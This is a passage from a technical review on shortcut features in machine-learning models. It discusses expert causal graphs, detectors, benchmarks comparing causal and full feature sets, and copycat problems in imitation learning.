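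None of these studies gave several experts the same problem and compared the causal arrows they drew, so they do not measure agreement directly. Indirect evidence suggests that researchers often disagree. *Let's DAG in* describes a project in which 174 research teams analyzed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, and a main reason was that they had chosen different variables. *Evaluation of confounding in epidemiologic studies assessing alcohol consumption* found that 85 studies of alcohol and heart disease varied greatly in how they defined and handled confounders. Some of this disagreement could reflect different statistical preferences rather than different beliefs about causes.

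### How developers can question experts

Experts can resolve some of this disagreement by drawing their causal assumptions as graphs. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, notes that scientists who argue over an analysis are often assuming different causal structures, and that drawing the rival graphs may show that the evidence clearly favors one. *Urinary tract infections in children* describes a graph that specialists from several fields built over multiple workshops. Many of its arrows were uncontroversial because they linked visible events in a clear order, and a moderated discussion was enough to settle them.

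Other projects collect opinions separately before reconciling them. *Building causal models in pain research* made one graph from published studies, one with researchers and one with people who live with chronic pain. Members of each group first gave their views individually and then agreed on a graph. The researchers commented on the other two graphs, and a final step combined all three. *Central venous catheter infections* interviewed clinicians from Australia, Japan and France for about 45 minutes each before a joint workshop. Recruiting across countries is an especially useful precaution when looking for shortcuts, because a doctor who has worked in only one hospital may know exactly how it treats patients without knowing that others do it differently.

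There is no established procedure for consulting experts, and *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* found little guidance on how to do it.

One difficulty is the number of questions an expert would have to answer. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) treats asking about every arrow as infeasible even in a moderately sized graph, so it selects the arrows for which an answer would be most informative. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) compares asking whether one variable directly affects another with asking which comes earlier in the causal order. Questions about order need fewer answers. A full ordering of 12 variables rules out half of the 132 possible arrows, but it does not establish which of the other 66 exist, and the choice of features depends on that.

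Developers also need a way to combine experts' causal graphs. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) describes how one graph can contain more information about a variable than another without contradicting it, for example by including another cause. Two experts may agree that rainfall affects crop yields, while only one adds that political conflict can lead to famine. In such cases, developers can look for a merged graph. If one expert says that hospitals prescribe aspirin in the same way and another says that they don't, merging the graphs won't settle the disagreement, and the developers have to find out which expert is right.

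### What mistakes in the graph do

A missing arrow in the experts' causal graph can make an unreliable set of features look stable. In the aspirin example, hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. Suppose the experts forget that smoking affects prescribing. Their graph then has no open path from the prescribing policy to cancer, so the developers keep both aspirin and chest pain as features. For a patient at hospital 2 with both, the model predicts a 67% chance of cancer, but the true figure is 28%.

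Experts cause the same error if they draw the arrow but wrongly mark it as stable. Marking a stable arrow as unstable reduces accuracy instead. For example, if experts wrongly believed that COVID-19 clouds the lungs differently at each hospital, the developers would drop lung opacity. The model would then give all patients at the first of the four hospitals a risk of 40%, although the risk is 80% for those with opacity and 23% for those without.

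Adding an arrow to a graph never closes an open path, so unnecessary arrows and marks can only make the test stricter. If a graph contains every true arrow and marks every unstable one, any set of features that passes is stable, even if the graph also contains unnecessary arrows. The effect of a reversed arrow is less predictable, because it can turn a common cause into a collider and hide an open path.

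Experts who are unsure should therefore draw the arrow and mark it as unstable. Ellison and Rhoma describe a cautious starting point, assuming that every earlier variable may affect every later one. But if experts also mark every arrow as unstable, no feature remains. A useful model requires someone to defend particular omissions, the task the survey respondents found hardest.

### Software that looks for shortcuts

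Detectors can suggest features that experts have overlooked. Most look for information about a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, in a network's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) brought together more than 20 detection methods and tested 13 of them on several networks' embeddings of chest X-rays from two collections.

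The detectors often disagreed. In the first collection, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex, and 6 or 7 flagged age and race. In the second, 5 or 6 flagged sex, and 5 flagged age and race. Three detectors also flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10, only 2 to 5 flagged any attribute.

The results differ partly because the methods can find different patterns. Probes, small classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the embedding, detected sex but missed race, while other methods flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that information about race is spread through the embedding in a less direct form. Developers who relied on probes alone could have concluded that this information was absent, although Gichoya and colleagues had recovered race from the same two X-ray collections with high accuracy.

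Requiring more detectors to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss strong signals. On the artificial data, requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms. The same rule flagged no attribute in the second X-ray collection, even though one of the collection's embeddings separated male from female patients almost perfectly.

Detectors, like Zheng and Makar's method, need a label for every attribute they look for. As Cajas and colleagues point out, finding an attribute in an embedding does not prove that the model relies on it. It also does not show whether the attribute's link to the disease will last, so a detector's output is best treated as a list of questions for experts.

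### Algorithms and language models as causal experts

Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data could also save experts some work, but different algorithms can give different results too. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* describes 20 such algorithms whose results differed substantially on one dataset of 1,808 cases. In *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, a study of high-risk patients in Denmark, graphs learned from data predicted cancer about as well as one that experts had drawn, but similar predictions do not show which graph is right about causes.

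Language models have a different advantage, since they have learned from a great deal of medical writing. *CausalChat* (2024) presents a tool for building causal graphs by questioning GPT-4. Three experts from the developers' university used it to repair a graph that had one reversed arrow and two unresolved ones. They praised it for suggesting confounders and intermediate steps that people might overlook. Their opinions are some evidence that the tool is useful for brainstorming, but they do not show how often its arrows are correct.

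In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), several algorithms vote on whether two variables have a direct link. A language model reads descriptions of the variables and the data, then rates from 0 to 10 how far to trust each algorithm on that link. The instructions also include the dataset's name, which creates a risk of contamination. Researchers often test such systems on well-known datasets with published causal graphs, so the model may have seen the graph in training and could recall it from the name without reasoning about causes.

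A fair test of a language model would use causal graphs published after its training, or graphs that experts had drawn and kept private. Researchers could also hide the dataset's name and reword the variables. If accuracy then fell sharply, the model had probably memorized the graphs. Even if accuracy held up, developers would still need local knowledge, because a model can learn from medical literature that aspirin relieves pain, but usually not how readily two particular hospitals prescribe it.

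### Making a judgement checkable

Since neither experts nor software is reliable alone, developers should record their judgements in a form that others can test. For each excluded feature, they can write down the path they distrust, the arrow they expect to change, the evidence, and who made the decision. For the donepezil prescription, they would name the path through nerve cell loss, cite the two clinics' prescribing policies, and note that they could restore the feature if the clinics adopted the same policy. They should also write entries for the features they keep, because keeping a feature assumes that certain unstable arrows do not exist.

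Some missing arrows can be checked against the training data. If a graph has no open path between two variables, they should not be associated. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* listed every such claim in its graph and looked for correlations clearly above 0.05 or below −0.05. Where it found one, it added an arrow that seemed plausible and repeated the test. Ellison and Rhoma caution that a graph can pass the test and still be wrong. The test also gives no information about arrows that will change only at deployment.

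If experts still disagree, developers can compare the competing graphs. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* recommends publishing more than one graph if several remain plausible, with a separate estimate for each when they require different variables. For a prediction model, developers could add, remove or reverse one doubtful arrow at a time and see whether the chosen features change. The disagreement matters only if they do, and the developers then know which fact to investigate.

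*Model Averaging for Improving Inference from Causal Diagrams* proposes combining the results instead. This works less well for deciding which features to exclude. In the aspirin example, one graph leads to a prediction of 67%, and its rival, which excludes both features, leads to a prediction of 10%. Their average of about 39% still depends on a prescribing policy that hospital 2 doesn't share.

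Developers can test a suspected path by breaking it in the test data, as Badgeley and colleagues did by matching. At the clinic that prescribes donepezil late, 160 of the 200 patients who go on to develop severe dementia take the drug, compared with 80 of the other 800. A model that used only the prescription would have an AUROC of 0.85. If the developers kept all 200 patients with severe dementia but only 100 of the others, 80 who take the drug and 20 who don't, the drug would be equally common in both groups and the same model's AUROC would fall to 0.50.

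A model trained without the prescription should do about equally well on the full and matched sets of patients. If its score drops on the matched set too, the model may be inferring the prescription from a proxy, or the matching may have changed something else, such as how ill the comparison patients are. The test covers only recorded variables, and matching on more of them leaves fewer patients. Badgeley and colleagues began with 5,970 test images and had 411 left after matching on all the variables.

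## Whether removal improves predictions in new settings

The sixth premise of the argument for removal is that removing the feature will make the model predict better where people use it. This can be false even if the experts are right that the feature's link to the target will change, because the change may be too small to matter.

### How much a link has to change

A small example shows where the break-even point lies. Suppose a model estimates Y, the severity of a disease, on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two measurements are available:

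X = Y + noise

S = kY + noise

Each measurement has independent noise with variance 1. The link between X and Y is the same everywhere. The link between S and Y has strength k, which is 1 in the training data but may differ elsewhere, so S is a shortcut feature.

Given enough data, a model that receives only X learns to predict X/2. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value) is 0.5 in every setting. A model that receives both measurements learns to predict (X + S)/3, and its error depends on k:

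error with S = ((2 − k)/3)² + 2/9

| Link between S and Y in the new setting | Error without S | Error with S |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Half as strong (k = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gone (k = 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Reversed (k = −1) | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Twice as strong (k = 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Dropping S improves predictions only if k falls below about 0.42 or rises above about 3.58. The link can therefore lose more than half its strength before dropping S helps.

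Whether dropping S helps also depends on how many settings change. If the link disappears in some new settings and stays the same in the others, dropping S lowers the average error only if the link disappears in more than half of the new settings. If the link reverses instead, about 19% is enough. An expert who says only that a link "may change" has not given developers enough information to decide. With limited training data, the effect of dropping S is even harder to predict, because removing one feature changes how the model uses the others, as Khani and Liang showed.

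### Average error and worst-case error

Subbaswamy and colleagues analyze the same trade-off for linear models with normally distributed variables. They prove that a stable model has the same error in every setting. In their main example, a model that relies on an unstable edge does better in a range of settings around the training setting, but its error rises rapidly outside that range.

Developers rarely know how strong a link will be in a new setting, but they may know roughly how much it could change. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew the strength at random from bell curves centered on its training value. The model that used the unstable link had a lower average error than the model without it on two-thirds of the curves, those with a standard deviation below 3.1, but its worst error was higher on every curve.

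The same is true of the example with X and S. If k has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the average error with S is (3 + σ²)/9, so dropping S lowers the average error only when σ exceeds about 1.22. But if k can take any value, the error with S has no upper limit, while the error without it never exceeds 0.5.

Whether average or worst-case accuracy across settings matters more depends on who bears the errors. A company that forecasts demand for hundreds of shops can offset bad forecasts at some with good ones at others, but if a sepsis alert fails at one hospital, its accuracy elsewhere doesn't help that hospital's patients.

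Developers can also keep a feature but rely on it less. When σ is 1.22, the models with and without S both have an average error of 0.5. A model that halves the weight on S to 1/6 and gives X a weight of 5/12 has an average error of 0.42. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a related procedure that starts with the stable features and adds unstable ones back as long as the expected error falls. Developers must state how likely each strength is to use it. In the simulation, the procedure had the same high worst-case error as the unstable model whenever it restored the unstable link.

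They then looked for the trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals. The models predicted the square root of the number of rentals from the temperature, how warm it felt, the humidity and the wind speed. Each season was a setting, so the researchers trained on one season and tested on the other three, repeating this 100 times for each training season. The stable set was humidity and wind speed.

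| Mean squared error | All four features | Stable set |
|---|---|---|
| Training season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range from best to worst) | 105 | 35 |

Using all four features gave better predictions on average than using the stable set, even in new seasons, but the results varied much more. The squared errors with all four features had a range of 105, so the worst was at least 105, since a squared error cannot be negative. The worst squared error with the stable set was at most 93, because it cannot exceed the set's average by more than the set's range.

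These figures illustrate the trade-off but do not test expert judgement, because an algorithm chose the stable set. It used data from all four seasons, including those used for testing. Developers choosing features before deployment would not have data from the test seasons.

### Sixteen tests of keeping only causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a much larger study, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, to test whether models that use only causes of the target generalize better to new settings. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into settings. To predict income, for example, they trained models on other US regions and tested them on New England. For unemployment, they tested on people without a high school diploma.

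The researchers sorted the features using published research, information from government agencies and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature was "causal" if it almost certainly affected the target and the reverse was hard to argue for. The "arguably causal" set included the causal features and any others that plausibly affected the target, even if the target might also affect them. A feature was "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly affected it and the reverse was hard to argue for.

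In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
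| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health insurance | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| ASSISTments (online learning) | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Length of intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
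| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained several kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to handle changes between settings. They tuned the models only on data from the training settings. Their main results come from about 42,000 trained models, and they trained another 468,000 to check those results.

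In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new settings, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features did worst. In seven tasks, these last models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

Keeping only the causal features did not make accuracy steadier either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between the training and new settings with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had a clear advantage only in predicting death in hospital, because the models trained on them predicted the most common answer.

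In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the target), adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new settings. Models given only anti-causal features, however, did no better than a constant guess in the training settings, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new settings.

Invariant risk minimization and four related causal methods did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough data to run them. Algorithms that search for causes usually found none.

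These results are strong evidence against keeping only causal features, but Bellamy and colleagues would judge each feature by whether its relationship with the target will hold in new settings. An expert following their procedure would keep high blood pressure in the diabetes task if diabetes raises it in every group, and would drop a cause whose effect differs between settings. Nastl and Hardt did not ask experts which relationships would fail in New England or among people without a diploma.

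In a check that comes closer to testing removal, they drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task and looked for any that did significantly better in the new settings than the full set. They found such subsets only in the ASSISTments task. This is some evidence that these datasets contain few features worth dropping. But a table with 25 features has more than 33 million subsets, so the check could easily have missed a useful exclusion.

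The exception was the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets lacked the feature for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt regard this skill as a clear cause of the outcome and do not explain the result. Students in different settings may have learned different skills, so that a question on rounding was easy for some groups and hard for others. The skill would then resemble the shipyard job, a cause with an unreliable effect. A rule of keeping causes would have kept this feature, even though removing it would have helped.

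Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features works so well. If two settings contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the features predict the outcome equally well for each kind, the best model for one setting is also the best for the other. They conclude that supporters of causal methods have to produce real datasets where those methods succeed. They name two promising candidates, which are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where the misleading asthma feature arose, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record system.

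### Why the causal features did worse

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks in which the causal features had fallen furthest behind: income, public health insurance and voting. They looked at concept shift, a change between settings in how a feature relates to the target. Nastl and Hardt had labeled many of the features with the largest shifts as causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in the insurance task. Many of the other features hardly shifted.

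A true causal mechanism should not change in this way, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the target. Either way, the test often kept unstable features and dropped stable ones. This supports judging features by whether their links to the target will last. However, Machlanski and colleagues did not train new models without the features that shifted, so they did not show that removing those features would have helped. Some of Nastl and Hardt's random subsets probably left out several of them, and none did significantly better on these tasks.

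They also ran a simulation in which one group of features reverses its link to the target. The target is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the "causal" feature, r is a list of "non-causal" features, a and b are fixed weights, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all the features did better. When s became −1, the model with only x did better. If r is a single feature, both weights are 1, and the features and the noise each have a variance of 1, the error without r is 2 in both cases. With r it is 1 before the reversal and 5 after it. The simulation confirms that exclusion can pay when a link reverses, which is also clear from the example with X and S. It does not show how often real links reverse. The labels are also confusing, because the equation calculates y from r, which makes r a cause whose effect changes.

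*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, hidden confounding. An unrecorded variable affects both the features and the target, and it differs between settings. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. As a result, the observed causes alone have no stable relationship with the target. A feature that does not cause the target can still improve predictions by providing information about the hidden variable.

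In one simulation, the target rose with a feature within every setting, but a hidden variable made the target appear to fall with that feature when the settings were pooled. A model trained on the pooled data therefore learned the wrong direction. Adding another feature that reflected the hidden variable improved the model's predictions in new settings.

Reddy and colleagues also repeated part of Nastl and Hardt's comparison on eight of the tasks, using five training methods. The table shows the average accuracy in new settings.

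| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes uneven errors across settings) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal features again did worst with every method. But with three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better in new settings than the full set. Only the ordinary neural network fits what supporters of removal would expect: the smaller set lowered its accuracy in the training settings from 83.6% to 81.9% and raised it in new ones by about half a point. With the other two methods that improved, the smaller set was also more accurate in the training settings, so the gain may have nothing to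 do with unstable links. These averages come from a few randomly chosen configurations, and the best result in the table still used every feature.

Hidden confounding explains why removing a feature can worsen predictions. The marker p-tau217, for example, is an imperfect but useful sign of unseen nerve cell loss. But this does not justify keeping every feature, because the theory assumes that only the hidden variable changes between settings, while its relationship to the features stays the same. This assumption fails for the watermark, since a new hospital can have many COVID-19 cases and print no watermark.

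Another reply is that the benchmarks may be flawed. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training settings are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) ask whether such benchmarks are misspecified and, according to Zuo and Wang (2026) in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that invariant methods help mainly when unreliable correlations shift substantially at test time. In the example with X and S, a benchmark whose settings all had k between 0.42 and 3.58 would always favor keeping S and would not test a setting where the link reverses.

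A benchmark average can hide poor accuracy in a setting where the shortcut fails. Suppose a model with all the features is 80% accurate in nine states and 50% accurate in a tenth, while a model without the shortcut is 75% accurate in all ten. The first model has the higher average, 77%, but would be a poor choice for the tenth state. This weakens the benchmarks as evidence against removal in a setting where experts expect a link to break, but showing that removal works there still requires a test in that setting.

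### Choosing features after seeing the new setting

If a feature helps in some settings and harms in others, developers could decide separately for each setting whether to remove it. Zuo and Wang propose a way to do this with unlabeled data from the new setting.

Their main example has a target with one recorded cause, A, and one unrecorded cause, U. A third variable, X, is an indirect sign of U:

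Y = A + U + noise

X = U − A + noise

If A, U and both noise terms each have a variance of 1, a model that uses only A has a mean squared error of 2, and one that uses A and X has an error of 1.5. If both models are trained on this data and then used at a new hospital that measures X less precisely, the model without X does better once the variance of the noise in X exceeds 3. A change in the average of U makes both models worse, but the model with X still has the lower error.

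The less precise measurements leave a trace in the unlabeled data, because X varies more and its correlation with A becomes weaker. The method uses such traces in four steps:

1. Train a separate model on the pooled training data for each candidate set of features.
2. Find which model has the lowest error in each training setting.
3. Train a selector to predict the best model from summaries of the features, such as their averages, spreads and correlations.
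4. In a new setting, calculate the same summaries and use the model that the selector chooses.

In simulations with many varied training settings, the selector chose the best set 97% of the time. This fell to 79% when the training settings contained none of the changes that appeared later.

Zuo and Wang also tested the method on the bicycle data, treating each of the 731 days as a setting. The method had a lower average error than predictions from any fixed subset of the four weather features. Invariant causal prediction had the highest error because it found no feature with a constant link to rentals and so predicted the same number for every hour. In a second test, on incomes in the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, the method improved only modestly on the strongest alternatives.

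The results support excluding a feature where its link to the outcome has broken and keeping it elsewhere. They do not support excluding it before training, because the method trains models with and without the feature and chooses between them later. The method also needs a batch of cases from the new setting, and training settings that resemble it. In the original watermark example, lung opacity appears in 30% of patients at the hospital that prints watermarks and in 15% at the other three. A fifth hospital with no watermarks and opacity in 30% of patients would combine them in a way absent from the selector's training data, though an expert could still explain why the watermark had become misleading.

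When experts can narrow the choice to a few feature sets but cannot say which is best, a small number of labeled cases from the new setting can also help developers choose. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for linear models. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from the disease's causes and symptoms. Experts know that one symptom's link to the disease depends on skin tone, but they are unsure about another symptom. Developers can train one model with the uncertain symptom and one without it, then use labeled cases from the new population to choose between them.

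Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labeled cases needed grows as the gap between the models' errors shrinks. It is roughly proportional to one divided by that gap. In the example with X and S, the gap is 0.167 if the link disappears and 0.0067 if k is 0.4, so the smaller gap requires about 25 times as many labels. Large changes, which do the most harm, are therefore the easiest to detect. Their procedure also compares the candidates with a model trained only on the new cases, to avoid choosing a candidate that does worse than that model. Expert knowledge still helps by reducing the number of candidates, but the experts no longer have to make the final decision before training.

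### A case where removal helped

The clearest benefits of removal come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded situations. The work of de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, begins with an imagined self-driving car. Its camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, so the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's next action:

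pedestrian → braking → brake light

A driving model trained on recordings that show the dashboard brake light can learn to brake only when the light is already on. If the driver repeats the previous action 95% of the time, a model that always copies the previous action is right 95% of the time on the recordings, but on the road it never starts to brake. Covering the dashboard removes this shortcut, so the model must rely on seeing a pedestrian to decide when to brake.

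The researchers tested the effect of removing a shortcut feature on two simulated control problems, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and on three Atari video games. One version of each model received the expert's previous action as an extra input, and the other did not. Both predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the models without the previous action approached the expert's performance, while the models with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted recorded actions better but played worse.

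"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reprints results from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in a realistic video game with and without information about the car's recent path.

| Measure | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

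Removing the path made the model worse on the recordings but better at driving, as the sixth premise predicts, although the number of collisions varied widely.

Imitation learning is unusually well suited to removing shortcut features. Developers know how the setting will change, because the model's actions will replace the expert's, and they know which correlation this will break. The remaining inputs also contain most of what the model needs to act well. Few of these conditions hold when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere.

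De Haan and colleagues used trials to find the shortcut instead of relying on experts. They trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, let it act with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the highest reward. This identified the true causes within tens of attempts on the two control problems. The method requires trials in the environment where the model will operate, which may be unsafe with a real car or patient.

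Later work made more use of prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 follow-up, uses the knowledge that the previous action is the misleading input, and needs no trials in the environment during training. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) explicitly treats the problem as a form of shortcut learning. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to ignore misleading features. On variants of the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent closed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap. The researchers had added the misleading features themselves, so they knew which ones to ignore.

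Completely excluding a car's past movements can discard information that is useful for real driving. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a compromise by Bansal and colleagues, who hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network also had to learn from other cues. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar approach, which helped on both control problems but on only one of the three Atari games. Their own search did better.

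Shortcut learning remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that a driving model given the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each such case has so far needed its own remedy or laborious further questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another. Some researchers dispute the causal explanation and attribute the failures to the model's actions leading it into situations the expert never encountered.
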